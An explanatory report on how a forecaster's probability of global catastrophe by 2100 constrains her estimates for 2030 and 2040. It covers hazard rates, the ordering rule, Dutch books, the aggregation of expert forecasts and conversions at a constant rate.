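# Whether a Catastrophe Probability for 2100 Should Constrain the Estimates for 2030 and 2040

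## What a probability "by 2100" says

People often state the risk of a global catastrophe, whether from nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or artificial intelligence, as one probability with one date, often 2100. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard, meaning hazards that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. An informal Effective Altruism Forum essay, *is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, gives 50% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and 3% for one from unknown risks, though its writer warns that the numbers are poorly thought out.

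A probability for 2100 is awkward for anyone who has to decide something sooner. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2100 at 10%, and a listener asks about the end of 2030 and the end of 2040. The forecaster may refuse to answer because she was thinking about the century and has no view on particular years. She may spread the 10% evenly over the remaining years and give each date its proportionate share. Or she may name a figure, such as one in ten thousand by 2030, that has no visible connection with the 10%. Each reply has some merit. But the years to 2040 are part of the years to 2100, so her belief about the whole period limits what she can consistently believe about its early years, and the question is by how much.

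### A belief about something that happens once or never

An engineer can often read a probability as a count. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a car fuel pump with a 30% chance of failing within five years of typical use. The manufacturer can check that figure by waiting five years and counting the pumps that failed. A probability of catastrophe by 2100 can't be checked this way, because there is only one such period to observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that if probability is equated with the actual frequency of an outcome, an event with a single trial gets a probability of either 0 or 1, whatever one might sensibly have expected beforehand. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. On that reading, "10% by 2100"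 would be false whether or not the catastrophe happened.

The usual alternative is to treat the 10% as a degree of belief and define it by a bet. A forecaster at 10% considers 10 pence a fair price, whether she is buying or selling, for a ticket that pays £1 if the catastrophe comes by the end of 2100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways this can fail. She may refuse to bet at all. She may buy only below 5 pence and sell only above 15, which suggests that her belief is a range rather than a point. The prize may also be worthless if she wins. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in the UK placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The standard repair is to ask what price she considers fair, whether or not anyone places the bet. That helps with the worthless prize, but the fair price remains hypothetical. The encyclopedia's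 *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* acknowledge that a bet on an unverifiable event cannot reveal anyone's probability for it, and extinction comes close to that case because no one would be left to settle the bet.

Scoring is the other test, and nearer dates have a practical advantage in it. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, score forecasts, made up to 168 hours ahead, of when an Australian river will first rise above a flood mark. On more than 81% of the 665 occasions, the river did not reach even the minor mark within that period. The method can still score those cases because it needs only the forecast probabilities up to the horizon and the fact that nothing happened before it. By the same reasoning, an observer at the end of 2030 can score a forecaster's probabilities for the years to 2030 without waiting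 for 2100.

One score that works this way is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 10% forecast scores 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if the catastrophe comes. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. One outcome is little evidence of her skill. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hope to learn more from a large set of forecasts, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes their plan to compare accuracy for 2024, 2030 and 2050.

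### Cumulative, interval and conditional probabilities

Most confusion about dates comes from mixing up quantities that all sound like "the risk in that period". T here denotes the date of the first catastrophe. "First" matters because some catastrophes can recur. A comment under *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, another forum post, gives the example of a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and a bioengineered one in 2060, a history that a forecast for 2100 counts once.

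The *cumulative probability* F(d) is the probability that the catastrophe has happened at least once by date d:

F(d) = P(T ≤ d)

With each year standing for its last day, "10% by the end of 2100" is F(2100) = 0.10.

The *interval probability* is the probability that the catastrophe first happens between two dates a and b. It is the difference of the two cumulative probabilities:

P(a < T ≤ b) = F(b) − F(a)

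For a machine part, NIST describes the probability of failure between two times as the probability that a new unit survives to the earlier time and fails before the later one. The forecaster is judging the interval from today, so her figure already reflects the chance that a catastrophe happens before the interval begins.

The *conditional interval probability* drops that allowance. It is the probability that the catastrophe happens between a and b, given that it has not happened by a:

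P(a < T ≤ b | T > a) = (F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))

The differences between these quantities are easier to see with larger probabilities than catastrophe forecasters usually give. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) studied Polymarket, a prediction market whose contracts pay one dollar if an event happens by a deadline. If traders care only about their expected winnings and do not mind waiting for payment, the price of a contract is a cumulative probability. On 21 February 2026, one week before the United States struck Iran, contracts on such a strike traded at 0.20, 0.63 and 0.75 for three deadlines. The other columns are calculated from these figures.

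| Deadline in 2026 | Cumulative probability | Interval probability since the previous deadline | Conditional interval probability, given no strike by the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 31 March | 63% | 43% | 54% |
| 31 December | 75% | 12% | 32% |

On 21 February, market prices implied only a 12% probability that the first strike would come between April and December, because traders mostly expected it to happen before then. The same prices implied that if no strike had happened by the end of March, the probability of one during the rest of the year should be nearly one in three. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) uses this kind of conditional probability as a baseline for how a trader with no special information would move the price of a contract with a deadline as days pass without the event.

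Fan and colleagues also divide each price into a part about whether the event happens and a part about when. Prices implied a 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year and a chance of about 27% (0.20/0.75) that a strike that year would come by 28 February. A century forecast can be divided in the same way, since F(2040) is F(2100) multiplied by the share of the century's risk that falls before 2041. A forecaster with 10% for 2100 and 3% for 2040 has placed 30% of her risk in the earlier period. Forecasters may well estimate this share less accurately than the total. In the geopolitical markets that Fan and colleagues studied, only about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing, but those markets covered strikes and wars on Polymarket, so the result is at most weak evidence about forecasts that run to 2100.

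### The hazard rate and the risk curve

An interval can shrink to a year, a day or an instant, and the conditional probability then turns into a rate. The *hazard rate* is the risk per year at a given time, given that the catastrophe has not happened yet. NIST compares it to the reading on a car's speedometer, which may show 45 miles an hour now and something else a moment later. In symbols,

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

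where f(t) is the speed at which the cumulative probability is rising at time t. Dividing by 1 − F(t) restricts attention to the histories in which the catastrophe is still to come. For a short interval, as the reference page *Failure rate function* notes, the hazard rate times the length of the interval is approximately the conditional probability of the event within it.

With a separate conditional probability for each year, h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of getting through n years is a product:

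1 − F(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Wang and Lu (2026) use this form in *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe* for a task that a catastrophe can wipe out at any step. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the continuous-time version, 1 − F(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard rate accumulated from the start to time t. The two versions differ little when risk is low. For example, a steady hazard rate of 5% a year gives a one-year probability of 4.9%.

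If a forecaster could state the hazard rate at every moment, those rates would determine F, the cumulative probability, for every date. These cumulative probabilities make up her *risk curve*, and "10% by the end of 2100" is one point on it.

A risk curve for a catastrophe may level off below 1 because the event may never happen, whereas the curve for a fuel pump eventually reaches 1 because every pump fails. Participants in the *forecasting thread existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum drew their own curves with an online tool that had no separate place for "never". They could enter a probability for an interval, or a cumulative probability by leaving the starting date blank. They had to put the probability of "never" after 1 January 2120, together with any risk of a later catastrophe, and explain in a note how much of the total meant "never".

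Participants in the thread were also asked which definitions they were using, because the choice can shift a probability curve by years. One person may date extinction to the moment it becomes unavoidable and another to the death of the last human, so they can expect the same future and still give different probabilities for 2040. Probabilities for different dates can be compared only if the event and the rule for dating it stay the same.

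### How the 2040 and 2100 figures fit together

There are two ways for a catastrophe to happen by the end of 2100. Either it happens by the end of 2040, or the world gets through 2040 and it happens afterwards. The two cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add:

F(2100) = F(2040) + (1 − F(2040)) × P(event 2041–2100, given none by 2040)

Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 3% probability by the end of 2040 and 10% by the end of 2100. Her interval probability for 2041–2100 is then 7%. In a hundred equally likely futures, the catastrophe would come by the end of 2040 in three and between 2041 and 2100 in seven. Since 97 of the futures reach 2041 without a catastrophe, her conditional probability for the later period is 7/97, or about 7.2%.

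The difference between 7% and 7.2% is too small to matter in conversation, which is probably why people rarely notice which one they mean. The difference grows with the risk before the first date, as the April-to-December row for Iran shows.

Any two of the equation's three quantities determine the third. A forecaster who finds it hard to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2040 can instead suppose that none has happened by then and estimate the probability of one in the remaining sixty years. If her answer is 9% and her estimate for the whole century is 10%, these figures imply a probability of (0.10 − 0.09) / 0.91, or about 1.1%, by the end of 2040. If she thinks that is too low, she has reason to reconsider at least one of the other two figures.

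### A forecaster at the start of 2027

From here on, this report uses one example. It is the start of 2027, the catastrophe has not happened, and a forecaster gives a 10% probability that it will happen by the end of 2100. That leaves 4 years to the end of 2030, 14 to the end of 2040 and 74 to the end of 2100. We specify the end of the year because the difference matters more over short periods. Reading "by 2100" as the start of 2100 would remove one of the 74 years, while reading "by 2030" the same way would remove one of the 4.

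Her 10% leaves a 90% chance of getting through the century, which she can write as a product over the three periods:

0.90 = (1 − F(2030)) × (1 − P(event 2031–2040, given none by 2030)) × (1 − P(event 2041–2100, given none by 2040))

She has stated the product but none of the factors. Her forecast implies a hazard rate that adds up to −ln 0.90, about 0.105, over the 74 years. Many different paths give that total, including one that is high now and fades and one that stays near zero until the 2060s.

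The listener's request for the near figures raises three different problems. One is to determine which figures for 2030 and 2040 would logically contradict the 10%. A figure for 2040 above 10% would, since a catastrophe by 2040 is also a catastrophe by 2100. Logicians call a forecaster coherent if she avoids all such contradictions, meaning that a single probability distribution could produce all her figures. Coherence is a weak requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can satisfy the rules of probability, and update on evidence exactly as they prescribe, while holding beliefs that most people would call crazy.

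Deriving estimates for 2030 and 2040 from the 10% requires a model of how the risk changes over time. The simplest model keeps the hazard rate constant. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a study of prediction markets, adopts that assumption for contracts with deadlines and calls it a deliberately weak baseline, chosen partly because it needs only one number and includes no view about when the event is likely. A forecaster who divides her 10% by 74 is making nearly the same assumption, perhaps without having chosen it. That assumption is wrong for her if she thinks the danger depends on a technology that nobody has built yet.

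Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and a model she believes then implies a probability for 2030 that strikes her as absurdly high. She cannot consistently keep the 10%, the model and her view of the risk over the next four years. Working out which to revise is harder than finding the conflict, because the arithmetic doesn't show which is mistaken and she has to ask what evidence she has for each.

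## What the rules of probability require

The rules of probability place only one constraint on cumulative figures for the same event. For the dates in the example, it is

F(2030) ≤ F(2040) ≤ F(2100)

The proof needs two of the axioms listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. One is additivity: if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. A catastrophe by 2040 comes either by 2030 or for the first time between 2031 and 2040, so

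F(2040) = F(2030) + P(2030 < T ≤ 2040)

The other axiom is that no probability is negative, so the last term cannot make F(2040) smaller than F(2030). For the same reason, F(2100) cannot be smaller than F(2040).

Any figures that respect this order are coherent. Take three figures a ≤ b ≤ c for 2030, 2040 and 2100. Put probability a on a catastrophe in 2028, b − a on one in 2035, c − b on one in 2070, and the remaining 1 − c on no catastrophe by the end of 2100. None of these four amounts is negative and they sum to 1, so they make up a probability distribution. Adding them up to each date gives back a, b and c. The particular years don't matter, and the method works for any number of dates. Here are three coherent sets of figures for a forecaster at 10% for 2100:

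| Figures for 2030, 2040 and 2100 | First catastrophe by 2030 | 2031–2040 | 2041–2100 | None by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01%, 3%, 10% | 0.01% | 2.99% | 7% | 90% |
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Her 2100 figure is thus an upper limit on the nearer ones, which can be anything from zero up to that limit. One in ten thousand by 2030 is coherent with 10% by 2100, though the two may have no visible connection. Each nearer figure is also a lower limit on the 2100 one. If news leads her to put 12% on a catastrophe by 2030, she must raise her 2100 figure to at least 12%.

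A ceiling of 10% rules out very little, since few people who give 10% for the century would want to give more for the next four years. The rule matters more to forecasters whose estimate for the century is low. Someone who gives 0.1% for 2100 cannot give 1% for 2030, even though 1% may sound small.

### What a violation costs

Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% probability to a catastrophe by the end of 2030 and 3% to one by the end of 2050. If she treats these as fair prices, she will pay $4 for a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe comes by 2030. She will also sell, for $3, a ticket that pays $100 if it comes by 2050. Together, the two trades lose her at least $1 whatever happens.

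| When the catastrophe first happens | Ticket she bought | Ticket she sold | Result, including the $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | +$100 | −$100 | −$1 |
| 2031–2050 | $0 | −$100 | −$101 |
| Not by 2050 | $0 | $0 | −$1 |

Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used "coherent" for degrees of belief that nobody can exploit with a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone whose betting prices break the axioms of probability is open to one. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

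Traders look for similar opportunities in real markets. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes pairs of logically connected Polymarket markets, such as who will win a state and by what margin, in which a trader can sometimes buy a set of bets knowing that at least one must win. The forecaster's opponent could do this by betting $96 that there will be no catastrophe by 2030 and $3 that there will be one by 2050. The two bets cost $99 together, and at least one of them pays $100.

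The threat of losing money is a weak reason to be coherent, though. A forecaster can refuse to bet, or never meet anyone clever enough to exploit her. Her opponent could even take the opposite side of both trades and give her a sure gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek uses this possibility in a mocking "Czech Book" argument for breaking the axioms. These objections don't apply if incoherence is a kind of inconsistency, as de Finetti and the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who first suggested the betting argument, both thought. Whether or not anyone bets with her, the forecaster makes a mistake by valuing the 2050 ticket less than the 2030 ticket, because the 2050 ticket pays whenever the 2030 ticket does and sometimes when it doesn't.

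*Should we agree?* (2022) explains that philosophers also defend the axioms by appeal to accuracy. The Brier score, on which lower is better, can illustrate this with the same forecaster. Suppose she changed her 4% and 3% to 3.5% for both dates. If the catastrophe comes between 2031 and 2050, her total score for the two forecasts falls from about 0.943 to 0.932. If it never comes, the total falls from 0.00250 to 0.00245, and if it comes by 2030, the total also falls slightly. She can therefore know today that another pair of figures will score better than hers, whatever happens.

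It doesn't follow that 3.5% is right for either date. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) discusses a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one figure must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which, and changing both to 45% could make a correct one wrong.

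### Adding a conditional answer

A forecaster can put her dates in the right order and still contradict herself once she answers a conditional question. Suppose she gives 3% for 2040 and 10% for 2100. She then adds that if we get through 2040, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in the rest of the century. Her first and last answers imply

F(2100) = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.15 = 0.1755

or about 17.6%, not 10%. To keep 3% and 10%, she would have to lower the 15% to about 7.2%.

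An opponent can exploit this conflict too, by selling her two tickets. The first costs $15, pays $100 if the catastrophe comes between 2041 and 2100, and refunds the $15 if it comes by 2040. The second costs $2.55, her fair price at 3%, and pays $85 if the catastrophe comes by 2040. Together the tickets pay exactly $100 if there is a catastrophe by 2100 and nothing otherwise. She pays $17.55 for them, but at her 10% she will sell the same payoff for $10, so she loses $7.55 whatever happens.

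Changing the 2040 figure would not help her, because 15% for the later period is incompatible with 10% for the century. If c is her conditional probability for 2041–2100, the equation rearranges to

F(2100) − c = F(2040) × (1 − c)

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so c can be at most F(2100). c equals 10% only if she assigns no risk to the years up to 2040. This limit applies when she supposes only that no catastrophe has happened by 2040. She could consistently give 15% if she also supposed that some dangerous new technology was in wide use by 2041.

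Language models let researchers try both tests on a large scale. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) asked models separately about logically related events and measured the profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against the answers. An inconsistency counted as a violation if it was at least as exploitable as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, OpenAI's o1-mini violated the ordering rule in 27% of cases and the rule for conditional probabilities in 41%. On questions made from news articles, the figures were 18% and 66%.

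Passing the conditional test was also the better sign of accuracy. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues compared on the website questions, the correlation between the size of the violations and the Brier score was 0.92 for conditional probabilities and 0.51 for ordering. The sample was small and the models date from 2024, so the exact numbers should carry little weight. The weaker correlation for ordering is unsurprising, though, because a forecaster who gives the same probability for every date always passes that test.

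### Violations that are only apparent

The ordering rule applies only when the estimates are for the same event and come from the same person using the same information. Many pairs of estimates that seem to break the rule do not meet these conditions.

The ordering rule need not hold for questions about the state of the world in a given year. A forecaster can give 4% to a nuclear war being under way at the end of 2030 and 3% to one being under way at the end of 2050, because wars end. World population may also be more likely to be down in 2030 than in 2050, since populations can recover. The rule does apply if the question is whether a nuclear war has broken out *by* each date. For extinction, the two kinds of question have the same answer, because extinction is permanent.

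Definitions can also change between questions. One Effective Altruism Forum writer thought that two Metaculus forecasts for 2100 seemed to contradict each other: 0.3% for human extinction, and about 12% for a fall in population of more than 95%. A commenter pointed out that these are different events. Extinction is more extreme, so it should have the lower probability. Using more recent figures of 0.5% and 3.5%, the commenter calculated that forecasters expected about one in seven such collapses to end in extinction, which is a possible view. A similar mismatch can make a forecaster's probability for 2030 higher than her probability for 2100, for example if she counts any disaster with a billion deaths for 2030 but only extinction for 2100.

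Figures from different days may rest on different information. A forecaster might give 4% for 2030 in January and then, after a surprisingly good arms treaty, 3% for 2050 in June. These figures are consistent as long as her 2030 figure has also fallen to 3% or less by June. Bets placed at different times can still produce a sure loss. Talbott (2001) constructs a set of three, one of them available only later, that costs a person two cents whatever happens. But such arguments concern the rule she uses to revise her probabilities, and don't forbid her to revise them when she learns something.

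Asking related questions separately can produce contradictory answers even when no new information has arrived. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three language models on basic rules of probability, including ordering. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, they could build a Dutch book from more than half of the answers for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4. If people are at all similar, a survey should show respondents all the dates together. Even that may not prevent every mistake, and some participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave figures in the wrong order.

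A ticket that an event will happen by a later deadline can sell for less than one with an earlier deadline because traders dislike waiting for payment. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites research showing that delayed settlement leads to discounts that vary with the payment date. If tickets pay only at their deadlines and traders want a return of 4% a year, then at the start of 2027 a $100 ticket on an event with a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2030 is worth about $4.27. A $100 ticket on the same event with an 8% chance of happening by the end of 2050 is worth about $3.12. If both tickets instead pay as soon as the event happens, waiting can't explain a lower price for the later-dated ticket, because it pays at least as soon as the other.

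Some catastrophes can happen more than once, so forecasts for separate periods can add up to more than the forecast for the whole period. A forecaster can, without contradiction, give 4% for a nuclear attack on a city by 2030, 8% for one between 2031 and 2100, and 10% for at least one by 2100. The first two figures sum to 12% because she gives a 2% chance of attacks in both periods. If she counts only the first attack, the second figure falls to 6% and the two sum to 10%.

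Dividing extinction risk by cause creates a different problem, because extinction can happen only once, so extinction from one cause rules out extinction from the others. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the 2022 tournament asked how likely each domain was to be responsible for human extinction by various dates. Each cause's probability must still rise or stay level from date to date, and the probabilities for all the causes must add up to the total for extinction. But a forecaster may mistakenly estimate how dangerous one cause would be if the others did not exist.

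Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI ends humanity by 2040. If anyone is left, she gives an 8% chance that nuclear war causes extinction between 2041 and 2050, and no chance that it does so before or after. Her probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 is then 4%. If someone asks her about nuclear war by 2050 "assuming AI doesn't kill us first", she will answer 8%. Her figure for 2050 is twice her figure for 2100, and both are correct because only the 2050 question assumes that AI doesn't kill us first. If she later decided that AI posed no risk of extinction, her nuclear figure for 2100 would double to 8%, although she had learned nothing about nuclear weapons.

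### Medians and averages

Published forecasts usually summarise a group's answers, and a summary may not satisfy the rules that each member's answers satisfy. But if the same people answer for both dates and each of them follows the ordering rule, the medians satisfy it too. Let m be the group's median for 2100. At least half of the group gave m or less for 2100, so those people must also have given m or less for 2040, and the median for 2040 cannot be above m. (In a group with an even number of members, similar reasoning applies to each of the two middle answers.) *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes building a group's whole curve by taking the median at each value.

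The difference between two medians is harder to interpret. Here are three forecasters, with the difference between each one's figures in the last column:

| | By 2040 | By 2100 | 2041–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecaster B | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Forecaster C | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Median of the column | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Mean of the column | 1.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

The medians for 2040 and 2100 are 4 percentage points apart, but the median individual gap is 1 point. No forecaster gave both 1% for 2040 and 5% for 2100. Forecaster A puts all of the century's risk after 2040, B puts one fifth of it there and C puts none, so a reader who treats the medians as a typical member's view will wrongly conclude that the typical member puts four fifths of the risk after 2040. If a survey collected separate estimates for the periods before and after 2040, the medians would be 1%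 and 1%, which sum to 2%, while the median for the whole century is 5%.

Means avoid this problem. The mean gap of 3.7 points equals the difference between the two means, as it always does when the same people answer both questions. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) shows that the coherent sets of probabilities for given events form a convex shape. The average of any points in a convex shape also lies inside it, so averaging coherent answers gives a coherent result. But one extreme answer can dominate a mean. If A had given 70% for 2100 instead of 10%, the group's mean would have risen to about 25%, while the median would have stayed at 5%. A survey can keep the median and avoid the confusion by also publishing the median of the individual gaps.

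### When different people answer each question

None of these guarantees holds if the respondents change from one question to the next. Suppose a worried forecaster believes 8% for 2040 and 20% for 2100, and a calm one believes 0.5% and 1%. If only the worried one answers the 2040 question and only the calm one answers the 2100 question, the published figures are 8% by 2040 and 1% by 2100, which are incoherent even though each forecaster is coherent. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* makes the same point about averaging the forecasts of judges who are individually coherent but answer only some of the questions. The problem is worse when the experts disagree and are also individually incoherent. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares ways of arriving at one coherent set of figures in that case.

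A 2023 survey of AI experts produced this kind of reversal. The post *is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports a median estimate of 5% for future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% when the question specified that this would happen through human inability to control advanced AI. The means were also reversed, at 16.2% and 19.4%. The post treats the narrower outcome as part of the broader one and takes the result as a sign that respondents weren't thinking carefully. That is one possible explanation. The medians could not have come out in this order if the same people had answered both questions, understood them as the post does and followed the ordering rule. But if different people answered the two questions, no individual need have made a mistake.

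Forecasters have discussed the same problem on Metaculus, where users choose which questions to answer. One reader noticed that the site's forecasts for separate causes of global catastrophe by 2100 added up to about 14%, roughly the same as its forecast for a catastrophe from any cause. The reader wondered whether this left almost no room for an unknown cause. Another commenter advised against that conclusion because forecasts on related questions "can be fairly inconsistent, due to different users predicting on each", and a Metaculus employee also noted the difference in predictors.

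A defender of Metaculus has argued that its users know about glaring inconsistencies and could easily fix most of them, but that nearly all the users are unpaid volunteers. This is a fair defence of the volunteers, but it doesn't make the published figures any easier to combine. The difference between a Metaculus forecast for 2100 and one for 2040 may reflect different forecasters as well as different periods. It is safer to compare only the forecasts of people who answered both questions.

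## Spreading the risk evenly over the years

The most common way to derive figures for 2030 and 2040 from a figure for 2100 is to assume a constant hazard rate. If no catastrophe has happened before 2090, the risk that year is then the same as it was in 2027. Under this assumption, the forecaster's 10% determines her whole risk curve.

### The constant-rate formula

A constant hazard rate h adds up to ht after t years. Putting ht in place of H(t) in the equation 1 − F(t) = exp(−H(t)) gives

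F(t) = 1 − exp(−ht)

where t counts the years from the start of 2027. Solving for h gives

h = −ln(1 − F(t)) / t

For 10% over 74 years, h is −ln(0.90)/74, or about 0.142% a year. Putting this rate back into the first formula gives the near figures:

F(2030) = 1 − exp(−0.00142 × 4) ≈ 0.57%

F(2040) = 1 − exp(−0.00142 × 14) ≈ 1.97%

A shortcut avoids calculating h. The chance of getting through 4 of the 74 years is 0.90 raised to the power 4/74, or about 99.43%.

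Wang and Lu call this kind of catastrophe memoryless. If none has happened by the end of 2050, the probability of one in the next four years is 0.57%, the same as in the first four.

### Where simple division goes wrong

Dividing a 10% risk evenly over 74 years gives 0.135% a year, or 0.54% by 2030 and 1.89% by 2040. These figures are so close to the constant-rate ones that the choice of method hardly matters unless the total risk is large.

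The US Geological Survey's *100 year flood* defines the term as a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood* puts the chance that a house will flood during a 30-year mortgage at 26%, which is 1 − 0.99³⁰. Multiplying 1% by 30 instead gives 0.30, the average number of floods in 30 years. This average is higher than the chance of at least one flood because it counts a future with two floods twice. Over a century, the chance of at least one flood is about 63%, but the same multiplication gives 100%.

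Multiplying a yearly risk by the number of years overstates the long-range figure, so dividing a long-range figure by the number of years understates the near-term ones. The table compares the two methods for three forecasters.

| Figure for 2100 | By 2030, constant rate | By 2030, simple division | By 2040, constant rate | By 2040, simple division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.57% | 0.54% | 1.97% | 1.89% |
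| 50% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 12.3% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 11.7% | 4.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |

Dividing the total probability by the number of years gives each year an equal share. But fewer futures reach the later years without a catastrophe, so the hazard rate has to rise to keep the shares equal. A forecaster at 90% who divides by 74 years has assumed, probably without meaning to, that the hazard rate rises tenfold, from about 1.2% a year in 2027 to about 12% a year in 2100.

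### Conversions in print

One version of Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates has extra columns that convert published figures into yearly and century rates. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds that present civilisation would survive the century at no better than fifty-fifty. The spreadsheet treats this as a 50% risk over 97 years and converts it to 0.71% a year. Simple division would give 0.52%. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 17% for an existential catastrophe by 2120 becomes 0.19% a year.

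Converting estimates to the same period makes it possible to compare those with different horizons. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30% or more over five centuries, which sounds worse than Ord's 17% over one. Converted at a constant rate, Leslie's 30% is only 6.9% a century. The converted estimates still describe different events, since Rees was judging the survival of civilisation, Leslie extinction, and Ord any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The constant rate is also an assumption added by whoever did the conversion, and Leslie might have thought most of the danger lay in the first of the five centuries. Another entry, by Wells, is a yearly extinction risk of 0.3–0.4% "as of 2009". The spreadsheet extends it to 29.57% a century, but Wells could hold the 2009 estimate without accepting that figure.

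In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley use a conversion of this kind to argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on prevention. They take three of Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. They treat the three as independent, which gives a 17% chance of at least one, and assume a constant risk per decade, which gives 1.85% for the next ten years. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so they estimate that a US citizen has about a 1% chance of dying in one within the decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

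Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the assumption is open to doubt. The critical period for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away, and much of the nuclear risk may come from future technology that makes a first strike more tempting. But they also expect the world to be better prepared in later decades. With the other two risks spread evenly, the same estimates for the century would give a total of about 0.8% for the decade if AI posed no danger until afterwards, and nearly 11% if all of the AI risk fell within it.

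A forecaster who has given figures for two dates can test whether her rate is constant. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, quotes a 2013 survey in which the median expert gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2020 and 50% by 2050. The first figure implies a constant rate of about 1.5% a year and the second about 1.9%, so the experts' medians imply a rate that rises somewhat. (The essay itself gives 1.11% a year for the longer period. This appears to be a slip, because at that rate the chance by 2050 would be only about 34%.)

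### The argument for a constant rate

The argument has three premises:

1. The same process could cause the catastrophe in any year, and that process works in the same way throughout the period.
2. Nothing the forecaster knows makes one year more dangerous than another.
3. A year without a catastrophe tells her nothing about the risk in the next.

If all three hold, every year has the same conditional probability of a catastrophe, and 10% by 2100 is enough to calculate it.

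Asteroid impacts nearly meet the premises. The solar system will not change much by 2100, and unless astronomers find a large object on course for Earth, no year stands out as riskier than the others. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, quote a yearly chance of one in ten million for an impact large enough to cause extinction. Over 74 years, that is less than one in a hundred thousand. They also describe how researchers estimate a yearly rate for supervolcanic eruptions by counting past ones.

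The yearly risk of a flood can change, even though floods are the textbook example of a constant risk. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that the agency studies how flood frequency changes with urbanisation, and FloodSmart Canada expects extreme weather to increase as the climate changes. The 26% figure for a new mortgage therefore applies only if the river and the climate stay as they are.

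Natural hazards, which best fit the premises, cannot account for a 10% risk of extinction by 2100. Aird's database includes a 2019 result by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who used the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to set an upper limit on the natural extinction rate. They concluded that the rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, because at that rate the species would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting so long. Rowe and Beard warn that the historical record understates hazards that would have left no one to observe them, so the limit may be somewhat too low. Taken at face value, the limit implies a natural extinction risk of at most about 0.5% over 74 years. If the forecaster's 10% is for extinction, nearly all of it must come from human activity.

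The risk from human activities is much less likely to be constant. An AI catastrophe may need systems that don't exist yet, and a laboratory can't release a pathogen that nobody knows how to make. According to the forum essay *The discount rate is not zero*, Ord holds that the yearly catastrophe rate must vary over time.

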